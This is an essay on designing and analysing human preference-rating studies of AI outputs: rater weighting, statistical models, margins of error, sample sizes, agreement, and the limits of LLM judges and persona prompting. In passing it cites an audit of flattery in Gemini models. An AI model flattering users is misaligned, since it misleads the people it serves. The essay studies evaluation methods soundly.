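Some evidence supports the claim about knowledge. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of tweets about gangs in which people familiar with the community made better-informed judgements than other raters. In another study they cite, raters were less likely to find posts in African American English offensive after being told that the posts were in that dialect or the writer was probably Black. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect had apparently been misreading ordinary speech as abuse.

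Some raters might be given extra weight because they know more or because they have more at stake, and these reasons don't always favour the same people. If the reason is knowledge, a White linguist who has studied the dialect for years may deserve more weight than a Black rater who has never heard the expression. If the reason is stakes, members of the group deserve a say even when they are no better informed, but so does the person whose post a moderator might delete by mistake.

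One objection to giving a group's ratings extra weight is that members of a group also disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity was low among both women and men, and no higher among women. This limits what extra weight can achieve, but it can still be useful. If 80% of a group finds a response demeaning, the researcher has learned something important. If 52% does, the group has no shared view, and the fair result to report is that its members are divided.

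A more difficult problem is who defines the groups. A joke about Black women could call for a panel of women, of Black people or of Black women, and the three panels might disagree. Some statements set groups against each other, for instance by accusing one of hurting another, and so affect both. Fleisig and colleagues' software even identified racists as one of the groups. Nobody would want to give racists the deciding vote on whether an insult to them is acceptable. The argument therefore also has to assume that the group is vulnerable in some relevant way, and someone has to judge that too.

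The majority is also sometimes right. Members of a group might be offended by a response that accurately reports an unflattering crime statistic about the group. Their reaction is good evidence that the response hurts them, but not that it is false or that a model should have withheld it. They can also misread sarcasm or click the wrong button as easily as other raters.

The argument seems strongest for slurs, stereotypes and coded insults, where outsiders may not see the harm. Consistent disagreement from the target group is a good reason to review the majority's verdict there, but not to reverse it automatically. Fleisig and colleagues propose sending such cases to human moderators, which is a sensible way to act on the argument without claiming that the group is always right.

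### Does the argument hold for diversity and helpfulness?

The argument is weaker for representational diversity because there is usually no single target group. Suppose one list includes three Nigerians and another includes three Indonesians. If people see more diversity where their own group appears, giving Nigerian raters extra weight favours the first list and giving Indonesian raters extra weight favours the second. The argument provides no basis for choosing between the two groups.

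The claim about knowledge is still partly right, because Nigerian raters are more likely to recognise the Nigerian names and to notice if all three people belong to the same ethnic group. But a researcher can give the other raters this information in a short note about each person, which is easier than changing the raters' weights. For diversity, publishing the results by group is usually better than trying to decide whose opinion should count most.

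A group has a better claim when the prompt is about that group. If someone asks for important figures in Deaf history and the response lists only hearing teachers, Deaf raters are well placed to object. If a response includes a group but stereotypes it, the issue is harm, so the original argument applies in full.

For helpfulness, the affected people are those who would ask the question, and they may not all belong to one demographic group. Suppose a user asks how to care for tightly coiled hair. Response A gives clear, general advice about shampoo, and response B explains how to keep that type of hair from drying out and breaking. Most raters have never needed this advice and might choose A because it is easier to follow. The few raters with tightly coiled hair know that A would not help them, but the majority, who cannot judge this, would outvote them.

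The remedy is to recruit raters who need what the prompt asks for, whatever their background. They can judge well whether a response answers their question, but not always whether the answer is correct. For example, a patient can tell whether an explanation of a drug is clear and relevant, but a pharmacist needs to check the dose.

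## Calculating the result and its uncertainty

Two reasonable ways of calculating the result can give different winners from the same raters' votes, and the usual margin of error can be about half as wide as it should be.

### From votes to a score

In this invented example, a researcher tests two new systems, A and B, against the same baseline. Each test uses 200 prompts and 30 raters. Three raters compare the pair of responses to each prompt, and each rater compares 20 pairs, so each test produces 600 ratings. Raters say which response is more diverse on a five-point scale, which the researcher scores from −2 to 2.

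| Answer or result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| New system much more diverse (2) | 62 | 200 |
| New system slightly more diverse (1) | 260 | 70 |
| Tie (0) | 63 | 90 |
| Baseline slightly more diverse (−1) | 120 | 190 |
| Baseline much more diverse (−2) | 95 | 50 |
| Mean score | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Share preferring the new system | 53.7% | 45.0% |
| Tie rate | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Share preferring the baseline | 35.8% | 40.0% |

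System B has the higher mean score, but raters preferred System A to the baseline more often. System A's wins are usually narrow, and smaller than System B's.

The mean score also depends on the researcher's decision to count "much more diverse" as twice "slightly more diverse". The votes provide no basis for choosing that ratio over another. If the ratio were below about 1.4, System A would have the higher mean. The researcher should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the votes and publish the full breakdown of answers so that readers can try other ratios.

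### Several systems on one scale

The Bradley–Terry model, the relative of Thurstone's law that many reward models use, gives each system a strength and predicts how often one will beat another:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are the strengths of systems i and j, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Only the gap between strengths matters, so a researcher can set the baseline's strength to zero. The gap is then the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses:

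- System A: ln(322 / 215) = 0.40
- System B: ln(270 / 240) = 0.12

System A comes first because the model uses only which system won each comparison, not by how much. The model also predicts that, with a gap of 0.29 between them, A should beat B in about 57% of direct comparisons that have a winner, though nobody measured this.

That prediction assumes that one number can describe each system. If A's lists include more women and B's include more countries, raters might prefer A to the baseline and still prefer B to A, which only direct comparisons of A and B would show.

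The researcher should fit the model to every rating, not to one majority verdict per pair. *Video2World* (2026) did this in a test of coding agents that build interactive worlds from videos. Three raters judged 81 comparisons, and all three agreed on the direction in only 31. Using majority verdicts would have hidden the lack of full agreement in the other 50.

### Ties and groups of raters

The basic model has no place for ties. For the HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues used an extended version, the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which includes ties and lets groups of raters differ. The model first calculates system i's advantage over system j for a particular rater:

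η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

As before, θ is a system's overall strength. The term uᵢ is the sum of three adjustments to system i's strength, for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three on the same scale as a single one. The advantage η then determines the chances of each outcome:

P(win) = exp(η) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(loss) = exp(−η) / Z

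Z = exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν

The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and Z makes the three chances add up to 1.

System A's 600 votes fit an advantage of about 0.2 and a tie parameter of about 0.24. With those values, exp(0.2) is 1.221, exp(−0.2) is 0.819, and Z is 2.280. The model gives 53.6% wins, 10.5% ties and 35.9% losses, almost exactly the shares in the table. (An advantage of 0.2 here corresponds to a gap of 0.4 in the basic model, because η appears in both exponents with opposite signs. Strengths from the two versions are not directly comparable.)

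Suppose that for raters over 55, the whole second term of the formula is −0.3. System A's advantage becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the model predicts 40.2% wins, 10.7% ties and 49.1% losses. These raters prefer the baseline, even though System A is ahead overall.

A small group can easily appear to have a large adjustment by chance. The HUMAINE model limits this by estimating how large adjustments usually are and pulling uncertain ones towards zero. It also starts by assuming that most adjustments are small, so a reversal like this one would need a lot of evidence.

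For their leaderboard, Petrova and colleagues count a win as one point and a tie as half a point. System A would earn 0.59 points against the baseline overall, but 0.46 among the older raters. A model's published score is the sum of its expected points against the other 27 models.

### Matching the population

Younger people often make up a larger share of a rater pool than of the population. Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each group's result by its share of the population.

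Leaving out ties, raters preferred System A in 60% of ratings. Suppose that raters under 55 supplied 80% of those ratings and preferred A 65% of the time, while older raters preferred it 40% of the time. If people under 55 make up only 60% of the population, the calculation is:

- Rater pool: 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%
- Population: 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 40% = 55%

System A's lead has halved. It would disappear entirely in a population with 60% older people.

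The correction counts each older rater's vote double and each younger rater's as three-quarters of a vote, which raises the variance by about 25% and widens the margin of error by about 12%. It also can't make the older raters typical of older people in general. People over 70 who do paid tasks online may have quite different tastes from those who don't.

Petrova and colleagues apply census weights separately to the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. They therefore need to know each group's share of the population, but not the share of each combination of groups, such as older Asian Republicans, for which reliable figures may not exist.

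### Why 600 ratings are worth fewer

The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that each rating is independent of the others, but ratings in a side-by-side study are related in two ways. If one list in a pair is obviously more varied, all three people who judge that pair will probably say so. And a rater who likes long lists will tend to favour them in all 20 pairs. The multilevel models that Maurer and colleagues used account for both relationships.

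The intraclass correlation measures how alike ratings from the same prompt, or from the same rater, tend to be. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other ratings and 1 if they are identical. For a balanced study, the overlap multiplies the variance of the average by roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρₚ + (k − 1)ρᵣ

where m is the number of ratings per prompt, k is the number per rater, and ρₚ and ρᵣ are the correlations within prompts and within raters. Suppose these correlations are 0.4 and 0.1. Both are assumptions, chosen for illustration. With three ratings per prompt and 20 per rater, the multiplier is

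1 + 2 × 0.4 + 19 × 0.1 = 3.7

The 600 ratings therefore give about as much information as 162 independent ones. The margin of error is about 1.9 times (the square root of 3.7) what it would be if all 600 were independent.

The table shows this calculation for the invented data. "Lead" is the share preferring the new system minus the share preferring the baseline, in percentage points. The ranges are 95% intervals.

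| Result | Estimate | Assuming independent ratings | Allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, mean score | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| System A, lead | 18 | 10 to 25 | 4 to 32 |
| System B, mean score | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 0.08 to 0.52 |
| System B, lead | 5 | −2 to 12 | −9 to 19 |

On the wider intervals, System A clearly wins more often than it loses, but its mean score could be zero. System B's mean score is clearly above zero, but it may not win more often than it loses. The two mean scores are too close to tell which is higher. A fair report for System A would read: "Thirty raters gave 600 ratings on 200 prompts. They preferred System A in 54% of ratings and the baseline in 36%, a lead of 18 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 32). The mean score was 0.12 on a scale from −2 to 2 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.32)."

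Most of the extra variance comes from the raters because each person judges 20 pairs, even though the assumed correlation within raters is the smaller of the two. If 100 raters judged six pairs each, the number of ratings would be the same, but the multiplier would fall to 2.3. This effect is probably larger in the Flan-PaLM study, where each person rated far more pairs.

#### How much overlap real studies have

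*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) found an effect of about the size assumed here. Seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories side by side. In one set of 20 pairs, they preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 60% of 140 ratings. The formula for independent ratings would give an interval of 52% to 68%, a clear win for GPT-5. The study allowed for differences between pairs and between raters, and reported an interval of 43% to 78%, which is about twice as wide and includes 50%. In 12 of the study's 18 analyses, results varied more between raters than between pairs.

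*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports a similar problem with repeated prompts. The audit used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, it reduced the effective sample to around 1,716 and made the published intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings remained when the researchers reanalysed the data by prompt.

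Raters who work for the same company, under the same conditions, may also give similar ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that nobody has yet measured how strong this correlation is in preference data. If the shared conditions lead them all to favour one kind of response, collecting more ratings from the same workforce will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

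#### Estimating the interval from the data

Researchers can calculate the interval without assuming values for the correlations, either by fitting a multilevel model or by using a bootstrap, which needs less theory. In a bootstrap, a computer draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and draws 30 raters in the same way. It recalculates the result from their ratings, then repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

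The computer draws whole raters instead of single ratings because drawing single ratings can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models, one slightly worse by design. With 5,000 ratings drawn from the DICES safety data, keeping each rater's judgements together gave a p-value of 0.045 on one measure. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) Drawing raters afresh for every conversation gave a misleadingly low 0.019.

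*Video2World* resampled its source videos, keeping all the ratings for each video together, but did not resample its three raters. Its intervals therefore show how the result might change with other videos, but not with other raters. Three raters are too few for any method to estimate the uncertainty from the choice of raters well.

### How many ratings a study needs

To find out whether raters prefer one system at all, a researcher can use a rule from Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*:

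n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is how far the true preference rate is from 50%, and n is the number of non-tied ratings needed to detect that difference 90% of the time. If raters prefer the new system 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and n is about 731. Halving δ quadruples n.

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 ratings. That gives a rough estimate at best, since a result of 56% from 50 ratings has a margin of error of about 14 points. It is safer to decide the smallest difference that would matter and plan enough ratings to detect it.

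Many published comparisons are probably too small. Lee found that 17.6% of Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes were within 10 points of an even split. A study that finds no clear winner between two such models may have had too few ratings, so it shouldn't report that the models are equally good.

Comparing two groups of raters takes more data, because both groups' results are uncertain. Suppose one group prefers a response 50% of the time and the other 60%. To detect this difference four times out of five at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

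7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

ratings. The 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and detection rate. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 is a good round number.

These ratings have to be independent. If both groups judge the same prompts, most of the correlation between ratings of the same prompt cancels out in the difference between the groups' results. The correlation between ratings by the same rater remains. Assuming that correlation is 0.1 and each rater judges 20 pairs, each group needs 2.9 times as many ratings, or about 1,130 from 57 raters. A study with 36 raters from a minority could fairly easily miss a ten-point difference.

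#### Testing many groups

If a researcher tests 20 groups and none of them really differs from the rest, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

assuming that the tests are independent. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each group would have to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. That nearly doubles the sample needed in the example, from about 390 ratings per group to about 730.

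The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the differences a researcher reports, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It suits a first search for groups that might differ, if someone then checks the findings with new raters. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction.

### More prompts or more raters

A study that collects 600 ratings could use one rater on each of 600 prompts or ten raters on each of 60. Recent studies give conflicting advice on this choice, mainly because they are designed to measure different things.

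Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology recommend more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated model comparisons using datasets with several ratings per item. For every dataset, a budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure, and the smallest adequate budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual three to five raters are often too few.

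Whether to add raters or items depends on the measure. According to Korn and Welty, adding raters helps when the aim is to capture the full range of opinion on each item, but adding items usually helps more when the aim is only to see which model matches the majority more often.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one rater per item is best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories). For example, the same budget might cover three raters per item or three times as many items with one rater each. Taking a majority vote of three raters makes the labels more accurate, which increases the measured gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5. Using three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of three, about 1.73, so the extra items help more.

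The proof assumes that each item has a correct label, defined as the majority verdict of the whole population of raters. The paper is explicitly about cases where everyone accepts this definition. It does not help a researcher who wants to know whether a minority disagrees.

A third approach measures how much each extra rating adds. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets to test how well a few ratings predict the rest of a panel's votes. The second additional rating of an item improved the predictions only 32–38% as much as the first. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading ratings across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items, though the paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

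For the overall score in a side-by-side study, it seems right to spread the ratings over many prompts rather than collect several per prompt. Under the correlations assumed earlier, and with each rater still judging 20 pairs, 600 ratings with one rater per prompt give as precise a score as 207 independent ratings. The equivalent number falls to 162 with three raters per prompt and 92 with ten.

One rater per prompt cannot show how groups differ on particular prompts. The Google advice suits this purpose better, even though it comes from simulations of how well models match human ratings, not from people choosing between responses. A sensible compromise is to split the budget. For example, two raters could judge each of 150 prompts, and 20 raters, ten from each of two groups, could judge each of 15 other prompts chosen in advance because they might divide people. The researcher should calculate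 the overall score from the 150 prompts and use the 15 only to compare groups.

### What agreement can reveal

Researchers usually publish an agreement coefficient next to the result. Krippendorff's alpha, the most common one in this field, is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is how often two raters give different answers about the same pair of responses. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if the same answers were shuffled at random among the pairs. On a five-point scale, researchers can also give large differences between ratings more weight than small ones.

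Alpha can be misleading when one system wins most comparisons, because expected disagreement is then low. Suppose two raters choose the same response 85% of the time, so observed disagreement is 0.15. If each system wins half the time overall, expected disagreement is 0.5 and alpha is 0.70. If the new system wins 90% of the time, expected disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and alpha falls to 0.17, although the raters agree just as often. A low alpha in such a study does not necessarily mean that raters often disagree, so it makes sense to report the percentage of agreement as well.

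#### Noise or a real difference

When alpha is low and the result is close, the raters may be guessing or may have firm but different opinions, and alpha doesn't show which.

In the short-story study, alpha was 0.070, close to chance agreement. The researchers argue that most of the disagreement was sincere, because their quality checks found no sign of careless work and raters seemed to weigh qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity differently. One rater preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%, a gap that guessing alone would not easily explain. But raters could not choose a tie, and many of the stories were probably close in quality, so some of the disagreement may well have been guesswork.

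A retest is the most direct way to tell, because raters who are guessing can't reliably repeat their own choices.

#### Agreement within and between groups

A second test is to compare agreement within a group to agreement between its members and other raters. If the members share a view that others don't, they should agree more with each other than with outsiders. Random errors reduce both kinds of agreement.

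Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this into a ratio:

group ratio = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. The researchers applied the method to the DICES safety ratings. They measured agreement within groups with alpha and agreement between groups with a closely related coefficient.

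| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latino | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men had the most distinctive shared view, choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. White women agreed with each other less than they agreed with everyone else. Combining the two groups into "White raters" would have hidden both patterns.

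Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether a ratio could be due to chance. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, kept each person's ratings together, and recalculated the ratio many times. If random groups of the same size rarely produce a ratio as extreme as the real one, the group probably matters. This test accounts for the overlap between ratings, because every shuffled group still consists of raters with their full sets of ratings of the same conversations.

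Several of the DICES ratios were significant at the 5% level, but only the ratio for White men remained so after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. That group had just nine members, so the finding needs checking with new raters.

The ratio can also be high when there is little agreement either within the group or with other raters. In a second dataset, on offensive posts, the highest ratio was 2.2, for raters over 50 in the region the researchers call the Sinosphere. It came from an agreement of 0.137 within the group and 0.061 with everyone else. The group does seem to differ from other raters, but its members still disagree about most posts.

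A side-by-side study could use the same method to test whether Nigerian raters, for example, agree on which lists are diverse. Each pair would need at least two Nigerian raters and two non-Nigerian raters, and preferably many more.

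## Can language models stand in for missing raters?

A study may need more than 1,000 ratings from each of two groups of raters to detect a ten-point difference between them. A team that can't afford this can instead use an automated judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a human rater. Or it can tell a model to answer as a member of a group that the rater pool lacks, which researchers call demographic or persona prompting.

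An automated judge can be a fair substitute for one or two average raters on some tasks. The evidence that a model can simulate members of a particular group is much weaker, especially for the minorities a study is most likely to be missing.

### What the model receives

An automated judge gets the same material as a human rater. For representational diversity, the instruction could be:

> Read the request and the two responses below. Which response has greater diversity of the people and cultures represented? Reply with one letter. A: Response 1, much more. B: Response 1, slightly more. C: About the same. D: Response 2, slightly more. E: Response 2, much more.

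Demographic prompting starts the prompt with a profile, such as "You are a Nigerian woman aged 45." In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found three common formats. Some researchers tell the model "You are a Hispanic woman", some ask it to "Think of a Hispanic woman", and others write a short interview in which the person has already stated her ethnicity and gender.

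A researcher can record the model's single answer or read the probability that the model assigns to each letter. If the model assigns 60% to A and 40% to B, the researcher treats this as a group in which 60% of people choose A.

### How closely automated judges match people

LLM judges are cheap and fast, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge tracked the group's average rating more closely than 29 of 36 participants did, and was worth about two human raters. Adding more people improved the match a lot, but averaging several AI judges helped only a little.

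It is easier to agree with a majority than with another individual, so comparing a judge's agreement with the majority to people's agreement with each other can make the judge look better than it is. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared arguments in pairs. The judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. At that level of agreement on a two-way choice, a typical person can match the true majority up to 67% of the time, so the judge's advantage may be much smaller than it appears. The study also used a fairer test, which measured how well the judge and each person in turn agreed with everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of cases.

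The closest test of diversity used fiction. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that a language-model judge agreed with human raters about variety of genre, tone and style slightly more than the raters agreed with each other. Here too, the judge was compared with the raters' combined verdict. Variety of genre is also different from the range of people and cultures in a story.

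Other judges have strong preferences that people don't share. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, people preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, while the judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. The judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. It had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so agreement on old material doesn't guarantee agreement on stories from new models.

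*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as judges. Judges favoured responses from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, 55.4% of verdicts reversed. Random guessing would reverse half, so the order must have influenced the judges. These models are old, but swapping the order is easy enough to try with any judge.

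Using several language-model judges doesn't necessarily help. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where verdicts could be a win for either response or a tie, the majority vote of eight judges matched human verdicts on responses containing adverts only about half the time. A single small model trained on human preferences did slightly better.

#### A test for replacing a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It requires the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than

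allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha)

Alpha is Krippendorff's agreement coefficient for the human ratings. If alpha is 0.4, a drop of up to 0.06 is allowed, and the model passes only if a larger drop is unlikely given the data.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35.3% of the combinations tested, or 47.3% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

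Results varied widely by task. On the DICES safety conversations, human agreement was 0.20, and adding an AI rating lowered it for 10 of the 11 models. On MultiPref, the side-by-side dataset that Jha analysed, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. This is encouraging for helpfulness but less informative about diversity, where a model could raise agreement by siding with the majority.

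### How judges do where people disagree

Most studies have too few raters per item to show whether model judges work as well on disputed responses as on others. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings per item. They chose 50 real, open-ended chatbot requests, such as requests for slogans, and clustered many models' answers so that raters would see different kinds of response. For each request, raters scored 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs, choosing "much better", "slightly better" or "similar". This produced 18,750 scores and 12,500 comparisons.

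The 2,296 raters came from Prolific and earned about $15 an hour. They represented 38 nationalities, but 85% were American, British or Canadian, and 68.6% were White. All spoke English as their first language and had an approval rate of at least 99%. Even so, they often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly across all five options.

The researchers then compared the average human scores with those of two AI judges, GPT-4o and a smaller model called Prometheus. Each judge used two instructions, one about "overall high quality for achieving the user's goal" and the other about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The correlation with the human scores was 0.305 across all 750 responses and 0.070 on the 30 with the most varied ratings, as measured by entropy.

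Jiang and colleagues conclude that judges are less reliable where people disagree. This is plausible, but the drop to 0.070 is weak evidence for it. A correlation from 30 responses has a margin of error of more than 0.3. Five other ways of choosing the 30 most disputed responses gave correlations from 0.103 to 0.316, and the highest was slightly above the correlation for the full set. Also, when ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average is close to 3, so the most disputed responses have similar averages and leave a judge little variation to track.

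A more basic problem for a study of representation is that even a judge that matches the average perfectly can't show who disagreed.

### Telling a model to answer as a member of a group

#### Whom a profile helps

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether giving a model a demographic profile brings its ratings closer to those of the group the profile names. The study used 23 open-weight models and 43,402 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate single texts were.

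The researchers compared the full spread of answers, because two groups with the same average can have quite different opinions. One comment attacked politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women had rated its offensiveness, and the researchers gave Llama 70B a male and then a female profile.

| Rating | Men | Model as a man | Women | Model as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
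| 1 (not offensive at all) | 0% | 12% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 46% | 0% | 13% |
| 3 | 50% | 28% | 25% | 2% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 (very offensive) | 0% | 1% | 25% | 0% |

The women were divided, but the simulated woman was almost certain that the comment was harmless. The researchers measured the match with

similarity = 1 − d / 4

where d is how many points, on average, the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. For women, d is 1.3 and the similarity is about 0.67. For men, the figures are 0.35 and 0.91.

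Without any profile, the models were most similar to White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile had almost no effect on average similarity in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Similarity rose for White people and men, but fell for Black people, Asian people and women. The drops were largest for offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A drop of 0.087 is equivalent to moving 35% of the answers one point further from the truth.

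The models seem to have exaggerated how easily some groups take offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' average offensiveness rating was 0.052 above the overall average, but giving the models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the overall average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models matched people better overall, but they did not respond any better to profiles.

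Each text had only about six ratings, so the real spread of opinion within each group is uncertain. The results also may not carry over to side-by-side rating, where a profile that made every text seem equally more offensive would not affect the comparison.

#### When group information improves predictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They had models first estimate how people in general would see a text, then whether a particular rater would be more or less likely to find it offensive. Some models saw no profile of the rater, some saw one, and some also had to reason about how the profile related to the text. The table shows average accuracy for nine models across three datasets, where guessing scores 50%.

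| Prediction | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's verdict | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| A group's verdict | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| All raters' verdict | 67.3% | 68.0% | 69.0% |

Profiles hardly helped to predict individuals' ratings, and no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Averaging over many people cancels out much of the remaining individual variation, so small differences between groups become easier to see.

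Part of the gain came from the models predicting near-unanimous agreement less often. Without profiles, they predicted in 37.1% of cases that fewer than 10% of raters would object to a text. With profiles and reasoning, this fell to 25.6%, closer to the true figure of 16.8%. This is useful for estimating the views of the whole pool, but not those of a missing group.

To stand in for raters in a side-by-side study, a model needs to tell which texts a group sees differently from its usual pattern. Only the prompted models that reasoned about the profile did this significantly better than chance, and by less than four percentage points. The group results are also averages over many groups, so they could hide losses like those Occhipinti and colleagues found.

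#### Stereotypes, and people who all sound alike

Lutz and colleagues asked five models to write self-descriptions as members of 15 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. The descriptions for nonbinary people varied less than those for men and contained more words that set them apart from the reference group, such as "gender" and "identity". When simulating Hispanic people, the models sometimes answered in Spanish although the instructions were in English. Prompting in an interview format reduced stereotyping, as did using a name like "Ms. Hernandez" instead of stating an ethnicity.

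Writing a self-description is a different task from rating, but the models were also too uniform when they answered survey questions. Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on one answer in 88% of cases. Two of the five models matched the real answers less well than random answers did. The interview format also helped here, but Lutz and colleagues still advise against replacing human respondents with models.

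#### Is matching the average enough?

A simulated group could give the right average answer to every question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared Phi-3, a small model, when given profiles, with versions of it trained on Reddit posts by members of each group.

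The trained versions came closer to the groups' answers on individual questions. Profiles narrowed the range of answers, often to a single stereotypical one. The researchers then checked whether high scores on one question went with high scores on the same other questions as in the real groups. On this measure, 1 would mean that the model reproduced the real pattern. Profiles reached 0.158 and the trained versions 0.090, while two random halves of the human data reached 0.999 when compared with each other.

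Larger models might do better, but the same failure would be easy to miss in a diversity study. Simulated Nigerian raters could have the right average scores for both diversity and helpfulness, but give the false impression that people who value one don't value the other.

### When simulated ratings are worth having

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for simulation. It argues that under some common conditions, a model can estimate a group's overall opinion better than an individual member can. For example, if 60% of a group prefers response A, a randomly chosen member will pick A only 60% of the time, so a model that identifies the group's favourite 70% of the time is a better guide than one member. However, measuring the model's accuracy still requires ratings from real members of the group.

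Simulated ratings have also had mixed results as a way to fill gaps in real data. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, gave Llama 3.3 70B raters' profiles and compared its predictions with always guessing the average rating. Llama did better on three datasets and worse on two, which covered politeness and how well doctors communicate with patients. Encouragingly, results were generally no worse for minority groups than for others, but Xu and colleagues recommend using simulated ratings sparingly, labelling them clearly and never substituting them for real people's judgements.

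Automated judges are useful for pilot studies. A team with ten versions of a prompting method could use one to drop the worst few before paying any raters. Averages are more reliable than single verdicts for this. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of single responses correlated with people's at only 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, but averaging the ratings for each model improved the match substantially. Averaging can't remove a bias that affects every verdict, such as the story judge's bias toward reasoning models.

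A judge can also help decide which pairs need more human raters, as can Fleisig and colleagues' predictions of target-group ratings. For example, a researcher could run the judge with several profiles and send the pairs on which its verdict changes to a larger panel. The panel should also see some randomly chosen pairs, because the model may miss disagreements that matter.

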